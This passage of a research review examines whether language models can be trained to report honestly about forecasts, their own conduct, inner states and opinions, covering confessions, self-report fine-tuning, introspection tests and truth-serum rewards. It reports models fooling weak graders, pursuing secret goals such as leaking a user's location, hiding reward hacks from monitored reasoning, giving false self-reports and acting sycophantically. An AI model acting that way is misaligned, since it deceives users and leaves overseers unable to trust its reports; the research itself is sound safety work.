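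Chandak and colleagues came closest to a long-range test by training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 news questions and then giving it the consistency checks for 2028. The guaranteed betting profit fell by 15% on average, and a second, statistical measure of inconsistency fell by 4%. (These figures are from the paper's detailed results; its main text gives 44% and 19%.) The model improved most on checks that combine two events and got worse on the check on opposites, where the betting profit rose by 46%. This is weak evidence of better long-range forecasts, because repairing inconsistencies did not improve accuracy in the earlier study.

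Results from numerical forecasting are less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model did better than GLM-5.3, which did not have this training, on short horizons (56.4 versus 48.9) but worse on long ones (52.3 versus 57.4). Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) shows how a short test can miss a serious failure, though it tested models with no special training in forecasting, on curves, which are simpler than political events. At 16 steps ahead, no forecast for one family of curves crossed the paper's tenfold threshold for extreme error. At 90 steps, forecasts crossed it on 27% of the series for a 70-billion-parameter model and 51% for a 405-billion-parameter one.

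Researchers could run a better test without waiting until 2045. They could take an old model whose training data end in 2023, train it further on questions that resolved within weeks, and test it on questions that took until 2026 to resolve. They would have to keep later news out of the model's inputs, and the result would still cover only three years.

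## Can a model be trained to report truthfully about itself?

*Self-reports* are a model's statements about its own conduct, reasoning, knowledge or inner states, including claims like "I enjoy puzzles like this one." When a coding model reports that it ran all the tests and explains why it kept an old function, it describes something that has already happened, so nobody has to wait for an outcome as they would with a forecast. A log can confirm that the model ran the tests, but not why it kept the function.

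Researchers have made the most progress with models' reports of their own conduct, because a judge can compare at least part of the report with what the model did.

### Paying for confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that Joglekar and colleagues tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered a user, it receives a further message requesting a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer followed each one. It also names any uncertainties and close judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession on completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the score for the main answer.

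In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the counts right, and these labels could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had tried to alternate the counts and failed.

A calculation shows why the scores have to be separate. Suppose a trick earns the full task score of 1. The judge of confessions gives 1 to a report it accepts and 0 to one it rejects, and it detects 30% of false denials.

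| | Task score | Average confession score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model denies the trick | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| It admits the trick and loses the task score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It admits the trick and keeps the task score | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Admitting misbehavior earns a model more reward than denying it, unless the admission lowers its task score. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers comparing training without that penalty to an "anonymous tip line" where the culprit can collect the reward for turning himself in and keep the proceeds of the crime.

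The confession score is still an approval reward. As OpenAI points out, a developer who knew for certain that the model had broken a rule could simply penalise the violation, so the judge has to score the confession without that knowledge. The method assumes that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. That is plausible for word counts, because the evidence is in the letter, but less plausible for the reason for keeping the old function. If the judge can never detect a false reason, it will score as well as the true one, and may score higher if it sounds more responsible.

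On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers rather than of violations, so if the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of its answers, 22% of its violations would have gone unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. In such cases, the model honestly but wrongly reports that it followed its instructions.

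One experiment deliberately used a weak, easily fooled model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The trained model got better at fooling the judge with its main answers, whose scores rose while their accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell. The confessions became more accurate under the same judge, and by the end the trained model admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn a good confession score.

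So an honesty reward can still work with a weak judge when the truth is the easiest thing to report. The experiment doesn't cover a judge who dislikes the truth, which is the problem with approval rewards for opinions.

### Honesty or thoroughness?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that this training made the model more honest. Honesty training can only remove dishonesty that exists, and nothing in the training tasks gave the model a reason to lie in its confessions. GPT-5 Thinking also confessed fairly well before this training. Marks guesses that the model became more thorough. If it goes through every instruction when it confesses, it will mention the important failure more often, even if it hid nothing in its earlier, shorter confessions.

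Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu, two of the researchers behind the method, accept much of this. They had not chosen tests that would tempt the model to confess dishonestly, and they found no deliberate omissions when they examined the confessions from before training. But they reject the simplest version of the objection, that the model merely learned what the training judge scored highly. The training judge rated the general accuracy of a confession, while the judge in the tests had different instructions and checked for one specific admission, such as having answered problems incorrectly.

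Wu allows for a subtler bias. The training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, which contain more sentences that another judge could take for an admission. If this bias had an effect, false confessions should also have become more common, and on some tests they did increase slightly.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the run with the weak judge, in which the model did learn to cheat and its confessions improved at the same time. Barak and Wu credit the confession training. Marks suspects that the confessions would have held up without it, because in his group's unpublished experiments a model that learned to exploit a grader seemed, if anything, to get better at recognising such exploits. Repeating the run without the confession reward would test this, but they had not done so at the time of the exchange.

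Marks's argument is stronger on the main tests, because a model that never deliberately left anything out had no lies for training to remove. Thoroughness still helps a developer who wants to know about cheating. The difference between thoroughness and honesty matters when a model has a reason to hide something, because it can report everything else thoroughly and still leave out the item that matters.

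### Training models that do lie

Wang and colleagues (2025), writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, provide better evidence from tests of honesty training on a varied collection of deliberately dishonest models. Training on examples of honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% in five settings unlike the training examples, which still left almost half the answers dishonest. In three of those settings, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about a particular matter, and honesty training on unrelated subjects made it lie less about that matter.

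Wang and colleagues also tested a separate channel, similar to a confession. The model wrote part of its reply inside special tags, where training rewarded only honesty. To sharpen the contrast, they also trained the model to lie in its ordinary replies to the same questions, but the tagged text still repeated the lies. None of these versions did better than training the ordinary replies for honesty and adding the tags afterwards. Barak regards the confession results as evidence that a separate channel can work, but those results came from a model that was not lying in its confessions to begin with.

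Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used *self-report fine-tuning*, in which the model learns by imitating example conversations, without a reward. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one in two conversations. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says yes. In the other, the model gives a false answer and admits it when asked. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the admissions, so it learned to give wrong answers about half the time and to admit them when asked.

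They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, it planned a day trip for a user while sharing the user's location with an outside email address, under instructions to keep this confidential. Before training, GPT-4.1 denied having a secret goal every time. After training, it nearly always admitted to a secret goal when it had one, and it claimed to have one in only 0–1% of control runs, where it had none. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the trained model pursued the secret goals as often as before. OpenAI notes the same limit for confessions, which reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

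#### Admissions that match the model's belief

Li and colleagues also separated honesty from truthfulness. They collected hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, so it presumably believed that answer. One version of the training followed the answer key, so the model learned to call its wrong answers false and the right ones true. Another version followed the model's belief, so the model learned to call its wrong answers true and the right ones false.

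The version that followed the answer key mostly lost the ability to get the model to admit secret goals, while the version that followed the model's belief kept a good deal of it. The habit that spread to the secret goals was therefore closer to reporting one's belief than to stating facts. Outcome-checked rewards could weaken a model's honesty elsewhere, because a developer who scores "Was your answer true?" against an answer key also trains the model to deny what it believes on questions it sincerely gets wrong.

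The training also failed when the false answers were already in the conversation and the model learned only to admit them. It later revealed none of the details of its secret goals. Marks's explanation is that GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors every time it was asked, so the examples gave it nothing to correct.

#### The cost in factual errors

Teaching a model to give false answers can also make it get more factual questions wrong. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested several versions of GPT-4.1 on factual questions that the original model could answer. The version trained with the original recipe got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the original model when asked again. The summary of their post gives the original model's error rate as essentially zero.

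They tried to avoid the damage by using the model's own mistakes. They picked questions that it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time and trained it to admit the errors it really made. A comparison version used the same questions with wrong answers that the model never gave by itself:

| Source of the false answers in training | Wrong on facts the original model knew | Admissions under pressure to conceal |
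|---|---|---|
| Answers the model never gave by itself | 48% | 48 points |
| The model's own mistakes | 11% | 5 points |

For the last column, they put an answer in the model's mouth, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The figure is the rate of admissions when the answer was wrong minus the rate when it was right. Five points is no better than the untrained model. (The two columns come from versions with slightly different question formats.)

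The reason for the trade-off is still unclear. A natural explanation is that a model half believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them isn't really training in honesty. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing training on mistakes the model seldom made, in 13% of samples on average, with training on mistakes it made in 65%. If belief were the problem, training on the rarer mistakes should have worked better, but the two versions did almost equally badly. Nearly all these results come from single training runs on one model.

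The original method may also have worked partly because it made the model less obedient. The model had been told not to reveal its secret goals, and self-report fine-tuning lowered its general compliance with such instructions from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

A developer can avoid the errors by keeping the working model unchanged and questioning a separately trained copy about the record of the original's work. Li and colleagues found that this recovered fewer details than training the working model, but far more than questioning the untrained one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly puts the honest persona in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model does its ordinary work, so honesty training can't affect that work.

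#### Whether the liars were lying

In the secret-goal tasks, the model's instructions state the goal, so the model has the true answer available and any denial is false. It is harder to be sure that a model trained to lie knows its statements are false. According to *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving, a lie detector can be tested properly only on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it automatically.

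*Did you lie?* examined seven families of models trained to deceive or hide something. For most of the families, it found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The same doubt applies to measurements of honesty training. If a model produces a false statement only by reflex, without believing otherwise, training it to produce a true one instead changes its output without making it more honest.

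### A reward that punished the admission

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well, so the model could lose reward for admitting to one.

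*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the number of hacks grew at the same rate as those features. For every 100 hacks at the start there would then be 126 at the end:

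| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |

Someone who counted only hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement, while silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader no longer saw the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. A hack scored worse when the model mentioned it, so training made silence more common. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. The confession method avoids this problem by keeping admissions out of the task score.

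A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody penalises it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers gave models a hint to the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Further training on hard problems, with rewards for correct answers, raised Claude's figure at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Such rewards encourage a model to reason well but give it little reason to write down everything that influenced it.

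### From conduct to inner states

When a model reports an inner state, the judge has no transcript to check the report against. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to address this problem in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). They wanted to know whether AI systems have states that matter morally, such as pain or desire. We usually find out whether a person is in pain by asking, but a language model has read many human descriptions of pain and can produce another one whether or not it feels anything.

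They propose training a model on many questions about itself that have known answers, in the hope that it will learn to consult its own states and keep doing so when asked about feelings. Developers would also have to avoid training that favours a particular answer about feelings. Researchers could then check whether the model's answers about feelings are consistent across contexts and between similar models, hold up when challenged, and are supported by measurements of its internal activity.

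There are plenty of suitable training questions. A developer can ask a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, then see whether it does. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that models could predict this to some extent. A developer can also ask whether the model can do a task, then give it the task. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude models, when given a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform, sometimes claimed to lack the ability instead of simply refusing. That claim is a false self-report, though it may be the more acceptable reply.

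The weak point of the proposal is the step from questions with known answers to questions about feelings. A model could consult its internal states to answer the first kind, but answer the second by imitating human writing or repeating what its developer prefers it to say. It would still get a perfect score in training. So the proposal needs evidence that models have some access to their own states, and that training this access on one kind of question improves it on others.

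### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model can report correctly about itself without introspecting, since it could infer the answer from general knowledge about language models, as an outsider would. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) therefore compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

Researchers asked each model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would choose the short-term or the long-term option when given a certain prompt. They trained the model on its own past behaviour, then trained a second model on the same data to predict the first. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. This suggests that self-prediction involves more than learning patterns in the data, since otherwise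 GPT-4o should have done as well as Llama. When the researchers deliberately changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions about itself changed too.

This is evidence of *privileged access*, information about itself that a model can use and an outsider lacks. However, it appeared only on simple tasks. The models failed to predict more complex behaviour, such as properties of longer answers, and the ability didn't generalise to tasks unlike those in training. Perez and Long's proposal depends on such generalisation. The models could also have succeeded just by starting to work out the answer they would give and reporting one of its properties, which requires no knowledge of anything like a feeling.

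Without special training, models may lack even simple introspective access. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. These subjects are convenient because the probability a model assigns to a sentence directly measures what it has learned. They asked the models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with those probabilities. The answers and the probabilities were both usually right, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. This doesn't contradict the result from Binder and colleagues, who had trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues had not.

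#### Reporting learned behaviour

Models can also report habits they picked up in training. Li and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to write insecure code could state that their code is insecure, even though nobody had taught them to describe this habit.

Anthropic's *introspection adapters*, from April 2026, train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. Researchers can train this skill because they implant the behaviours themselves and so know what the correct reports are. According to Anthropic, the adapter also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. This is encouraging for Perez and Long's proposal because the skill generalised to cases unlike those it was trained on, which Binder and colleagues' models didn't manage.

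Training a model to report implanted habits is still far from training it to report feelings, because researchers can test every report of a habit against the model's behaviour. It is also unclear whether the added weights help the model express knowledge it already had access to, or work more like a probe that reads its internal activity and puts the result into words. The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat the reports as the model's own testimony, but not to someone who is only looking for hidden behaviours.

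#### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing a model's reports of its current inner state, because the experiment creates that state. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a concept such as "bread" and subtracted its typical activity to get a pattern associated with that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

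With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it rarely claimed to notice anything when nothing had been injected. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had intended it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for it. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the different reports must have come from the difference in internal activity.

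*Split Personality Training* cites this work and Binder and colleagues' as having demonstrated privileged access. That overstates an ability that failed in four out of five trials under the best settings. An injected pattern could also lead to the right report without much self-knowledge. It might disturb the model's processing enough for the model to report something unusual, and then make "bread" the most likely next word.

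In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald (2025) argue for a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than what an outsider could work out with the same effort or less. They tested models' reports about their *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model can sometimes infer that its temperature is high because its text looks erratic, but so can anyone else who reads the text. They found that models could appear to introspect about their temperature without meeting the stricter standard.

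### An accurate report or an approved answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a clear example of the problem. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to add and to explain addition, but its explanation didn't describe how it added.

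Most judges would approve of that explanation because it is clear, sensible and correct as an account of how people add. The researchers had to look inside the model to recognise it as a false self-report.

An accurate self-report would have been different if the state it describes had been different. If a model gives an answer only because training rewarded it, the answer stays the same whatever the state is, even if it happens to be true. For example, if a developer trains a model to tell everyone that it has no feelings, and it has none, the statement is correct. But the model would say the same thing if it did have feelings, so nobody can learn from the statement whether it has them.

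By Bayes' rule, a report of enjoyment multiplies the odds that the model enjoys the puzzle by

probability of the report if it enjoys the puzzle / probability of the report if it doesn't

If a model reports enjoyment 90% of the time whether or not it feels any, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the report is not evidence of enjoyment. If it reports enjoyment 90% of the time when it feels some and 30% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 3 and the report is useful evidence. A researcher can estimate both rates for the claim "I ran all the tests" by collecting sessions in which the tests ran and sessions in which they didn't. Nobody can do the same for enjoyment, because nobody can sort sessions by whether the model felt any.

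Each of the methods that work on other self-reports runs into this difficulty:

| Test | "I ran all the tests." | "I enjoy puzzles like this one." |
|---|---|---|
| Change the state and see whether the report changes | Stop the tests from running | Requires knowing which internal state, if any, is enjoyment |
| Compare the model with an outsider | Give another model the same conversation without the log | An advantage would show access to something inside, but not that it is a feeling |
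| Make the opposite report more welcome | See whether the model still reports what the log shows | A report that changes is suspect, but one that holds may only be well rehearsed |

Approval seems to shape how models describe themselves, even after training in honesty. Li and colleagues' model readily admitted to having a secret objective but was less forthcoming when asked whether its behaviour was harmful. This was partly because some of the secret goals, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't clearly harmful. But Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training on human preferences had made the model reluctant to apply words like "harmful" and "unsafe" to itself.

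A model's report that it dislikes a task looks more credible if the model also avoids the task, but the same training may have produced both the report and the behaviour. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), training on first-person reactions also shifted related behaviour in three open models, including how often they stated a need and whether they stopped after being told they were wrong. Agreement produced this way would be poor evidence that the report described something that was there before the training.

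A fairer test of Perez and Long's proposal would leave whole kinds of checkable question out of training. Researchers could train a model to report its confidence and its learned habits, without mentioning injected concepts, and then test whether it had become better at detecting them. If accuracy doesn't spread from one checkable kind of self-report to another, researchers have little reason to expect it to spread to reports of feelings. If it does, those reports would deserve somewhat more weight, provided that the developer had not rewarded any particular answer about feelings. Feelings would still be the hardest case, because a model has the most human writing to imitate on that subject and its developer is most likely to have a preferred answer.

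## Can honesty be rewarded without knowing the right answer?

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods for getting honest reports that are hard to check, such as a diner's report that a meal was disappointing or a model's report that it enjoys a puzzle. These methods score each answer by comparing it with other respondents' answers, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Economists developed them to reward people for honest reviews and survey answers, and in 2026 two research groups turned peer prediction into a training reward for language models.

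### Scoring a review as a forecast

Rewarding a reviewer for agreeing with the next one is the obvious way to score reviews, but it can reward dishonesty, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and that a good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a mediocre one 45%. A disappointed buyer should suspect that the product is mediocre but still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased. If she earns points for agreement, she does best to report that she was pleased too.

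Their solution is to treat her review as a forecast of the next one. Using the percentages above, the scorer works out what a buyer with the reported experience would expect. A "bad" review becomes a forecast that the next review has a 54% chance of being good, and a "good" review becomes a forecast of 71%. The scorer then applies a proper scoring rule. The table uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

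| Her review | Score if the next review is good | Score if the next review is bad | Average she expects, having been disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Her real estimate is 54%, so the proper scoring rule gives an honest review a better average score. She doesn't need to do the calculation herself, as long as she trusts the scorer to do it.

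Miller and colleagues intended the method for questions that have no objective outcome or whose outcome comes too late to motivate anyone. That would include both opinions and forecasts for 2045. The method requires that people with different experiences expect different answers from the next reviewer, and that the scorer know all the percentages in advance.

### Why an equilibrium isn't enough

The argument assumes the next reviewer is honest. Honesty is then an *equilibrium*, which means nobody gains by lying while everyone else tells the truth. But the same scoring method can have other equilibria. Suppose every buyer writes "good" regardless of what happened. A buyer who also writes "good" scores −0.34 every time, and one who writes "bad" scores −0.62, so nobody gains by switching to "bad".

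The dishonest equilibrium also pays better. In this example honest buyers average about −0.63, well below the −0.34 that everyone gets for blanket praise.

Strangers reviewing a product might never coordinate on a dishonest strategy, but copies of a language model don't have to coordinate, because training pushes them all towards whatever scores well. So proving that honesty is an equilibrium is not enough. Honesty should also score at least as well as the other equilibria, and the model should begin training close enough to honesty to end up honest.

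### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) works without the percentages and removes the reward for blanket praise. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the whole group will answer. The first part of the score depends on the answer:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the group predicted. The second part depends on the respondent's own prediction. For a yes-or-no question it is

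prediction score = x × ln(y/x) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − x))

where *x* is the actual share of "yes" answers and *y* is the share the respondent predicted. This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose ten people say whether it is wrong to keep elephants in zoos. All ten predict an even split, and seven say yes:

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
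|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (7 people) | ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| No (3 people) | ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 | −0.08 | −0.59 |

The majority answer scored higher here only because the group had underestimated how many people would give it. If all ten had predicted that 90% would say "yes", a "yes" would have earned ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 and a "no" would have earned ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10.

Honest answers earn a higher expected score because people can reasonably treat their own view as evidence of what others think. The disappointed buyer expects 46% of buyers to write "bad". She also knows that pleased buyers expect only 29%, so she expects the group's predictions to average about 37%. She therefore thinks "bad" will probably be more common than the group predicts, and "good" less common. In a very large group of honest buyers, her expected information score is about +0.15 if she writes "bad"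 and −0.19 if she writes "good".

Under the Bayesian truth serum, if everyone gives the same answer, such as praise, and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and everyone scores zero. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think and predicts others' answers accordingly. Reversing every answer and every prediction leaves the scores unchanged, so everyone scores the same as if they had been honest.

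*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests of the serum, a scoring method, on people. In most of the tests, participants said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. The method is meant for private matters such as opinions and tastes, but these tests used invented items so that the experimenters could tell when a claim was false.

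### A weak model that predicts the answers

Counting shares works for yes-or-no questions but not for answers several paragraphs long. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead use a language model, which they call the expert, to measure how well one answer predicts another. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Several models answer a question, and the procedure for each pair of answers, A and B, is:

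1. The expert estimates the probability of answer B from the question alone.
2. It reads answer A and estimates the probability of B again.
3. The score of A rises by ln(second probability) − ln(first probability).

A gains 0.69 if reading it doubles the probability of B, and loses 0.69 if reading it halves that probability. Each answer's total is the sum of its gains and losses over all pairs, and over all experts if there are several.

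The method relies on informed answers being better predictors than uninformed ones. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong is less able to predict the correct solution. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, provided all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers. They also prove that honesty remains close to an equilibrium when expectations differ, if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

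In the training experiment, researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage with peer prediction. Four copies of Llama answered questions, one of them under instructions to deceive, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters supplied the probabilities. The researchers trained the damaged model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without the answer key. Training on a judge model's verdicts worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

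#### When the judge is weaker than the model

Peer prediction had the largest advantage over a judge when the models giving the answers were much more capable than the model checking them. Qiu and colleagues tested how well each method's scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. A judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the one checking them. The trend also appeared with a model that Wen and colleagues had trained by RLHF, which had learned to mislead people without being told to.

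They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. Jurors who can solve a case alone gain little from a witness. Those who can't must rely on the testimony, so an honest witness makes their predictions much better and a lying one makes them much worse. The difference between the two scores therefore grows as the juror gets weaker.

The pattern had exceptions. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive version on about 79% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, it did so on only 44%, which is below chance. A capable judge also identified correct answers better than peer prediction did. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation with correctness was 0.24 for judging and −0.16 for peer prediction. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, peer prediction did better, at 0.19 compared with −0.02 for judging.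 Peer prediction is therefore most useful to a developer who has no judge strong enough for the task.

Because the expert predicts what other models wrote, a falsehood that most of them share can score well. In one test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers generally still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

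### The truth serum as a training reward

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) have one model answer each question 64 times and treat the answers as a crowd's. GRPO already requires a group of answers to each question, so they score that group with the truth serum and use the scores as rewards. Each response contains a true-or-false answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". Every training question includes a user's opinion, which a sycophantic response repeats.

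In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward that never used the correct answers. The 800 training questions covered general knowledge, science, common myths and similar subjects. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user gave an opinion, and fell by 2 percentage points when the user gave none.

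Whether the serum discourages sycophancy depends on what the group predicts. Suppose 40 of the 64 responses repeat the user's "true" and the other 24 say "false":

| Share of "true" the group predicted | Information score for "true" | Information score for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.25 | +0.63 |
| 50% | +0.22 | −0.29 |

In the second row, the group's predictions underestimate its own sycophancy, and the reward encourages more of it. The prediction score is meant to prevent this by making the predictions accurate. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that if the predictions are as good as they can be and the group is large enough, a response that reports the model's own answer gets a higher reward, on average across many questions, than one that repeats the user's. The order can still reverse on a particular question. They don't prove that training will make the model less sycophantic, and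 they expected sycophancy to rise at first, while the predictions were still poor. It did in four of the five runs that used some form of the serum.

#### Which part of the reward does the work?

They then trained the model with each part of the reward by itself, and with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The changes are in percentage points:

| Reward | Answers that change with the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
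|---|---|---|
| Both parts of the serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

The information score's failure fits the theory. With nothing to keep its predictions accurate, the model gave a single answer to everything in the format it had trained on. The prediction score achieved over two thirds of the full reduction, which is harder to explain because the score doesn't depend on the answer and so gives no direct reason to prefer an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have helped, because it told the model that answers more common than expected would be rewarded. Another possible explanation is that responses with better predictions also tend to have better answers, but the researchers tested neither.

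They also compared the serum with three other peer-prediction mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What earns a response its reward | Answers that change | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer more common than the group predicted, and an accurate prediction | −19.0 | +13 |
| Peer truth serum | Matching another response, with more for an answer that has been rare in the past | −15.0 | +14 |
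| Robust truth serum | An accurate prediction, and an answer that improves a second response's prediction of a third | +11.3 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum, randomised | The same, with a fixed total reward for the group | +0.2 | −5 |

The robust version has a stronger guarantee than the original, since honesty is an equilibrium in any group of three or more, but it did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers is what matters. Without it, a group that drifts towards the user's opinion is not penalized, because its members still match one another. But the robust scores are also much noisier, because each depends on two other responses instead of all 64. One run per mechanism on one set of questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

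The main result also did not carry over well to other models. Of four other small models, only Phi-3 became clearly less sycophantic when answering single questions, and only in the training format. Phi-3 later settled on the same answer to every question, which counts as zero sycophancy on this measure because the answer doesn't change with the user's opinion. The researchers therefore used the answer key to pick an earlier version of the model.

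There is little reason to use the serum except on questions without known answers. Training on synthetic examples with known answers cut the share of changed answers to 1% and used about one eightieth as much compute as the serum.

### Has either method worked on opinions?

All 37,079 of Qiu and colleagues' questions, including those on philosophy and the humanities, had answers that a program could check, so their experiments did not test claims that cannot be checked. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities, where questions are closer to opinion. It was −0.56 in general knowledge, so subjectivity can't be the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' expectations about one another's answers differ more outside the sciences, which would weaken the method's guarantee. If they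 are right, contested opinions should be even harder to score.

Mytsyk and colleagues came closer with a second test, which used five-turn conversations in which the user keeps pushing back. Of its 500 items, 100 were debate questions with no correct answer, and the model succeeded on those by sticking to its first answer. The other items involved stereotypes and false assumptions. Over the whole test, all five models they trained held their positions for longer, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them.

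The debate items measure only stability, though, not honesty. A model that always said "true" would get a perfect score on them, and Phi-3 reached that score early in training.

They probably could not have shown more, because proving that a reward makes opinions honest requires knowing the opinions. A researcher could plant an opinion, for instance by training a model to favour rent caps across many different tasks. As with models trained to lie, the researcher would have to confirm that the model really held the view. The researcher could then train the model to agree with users and test whether the truth serum restores the planted view.

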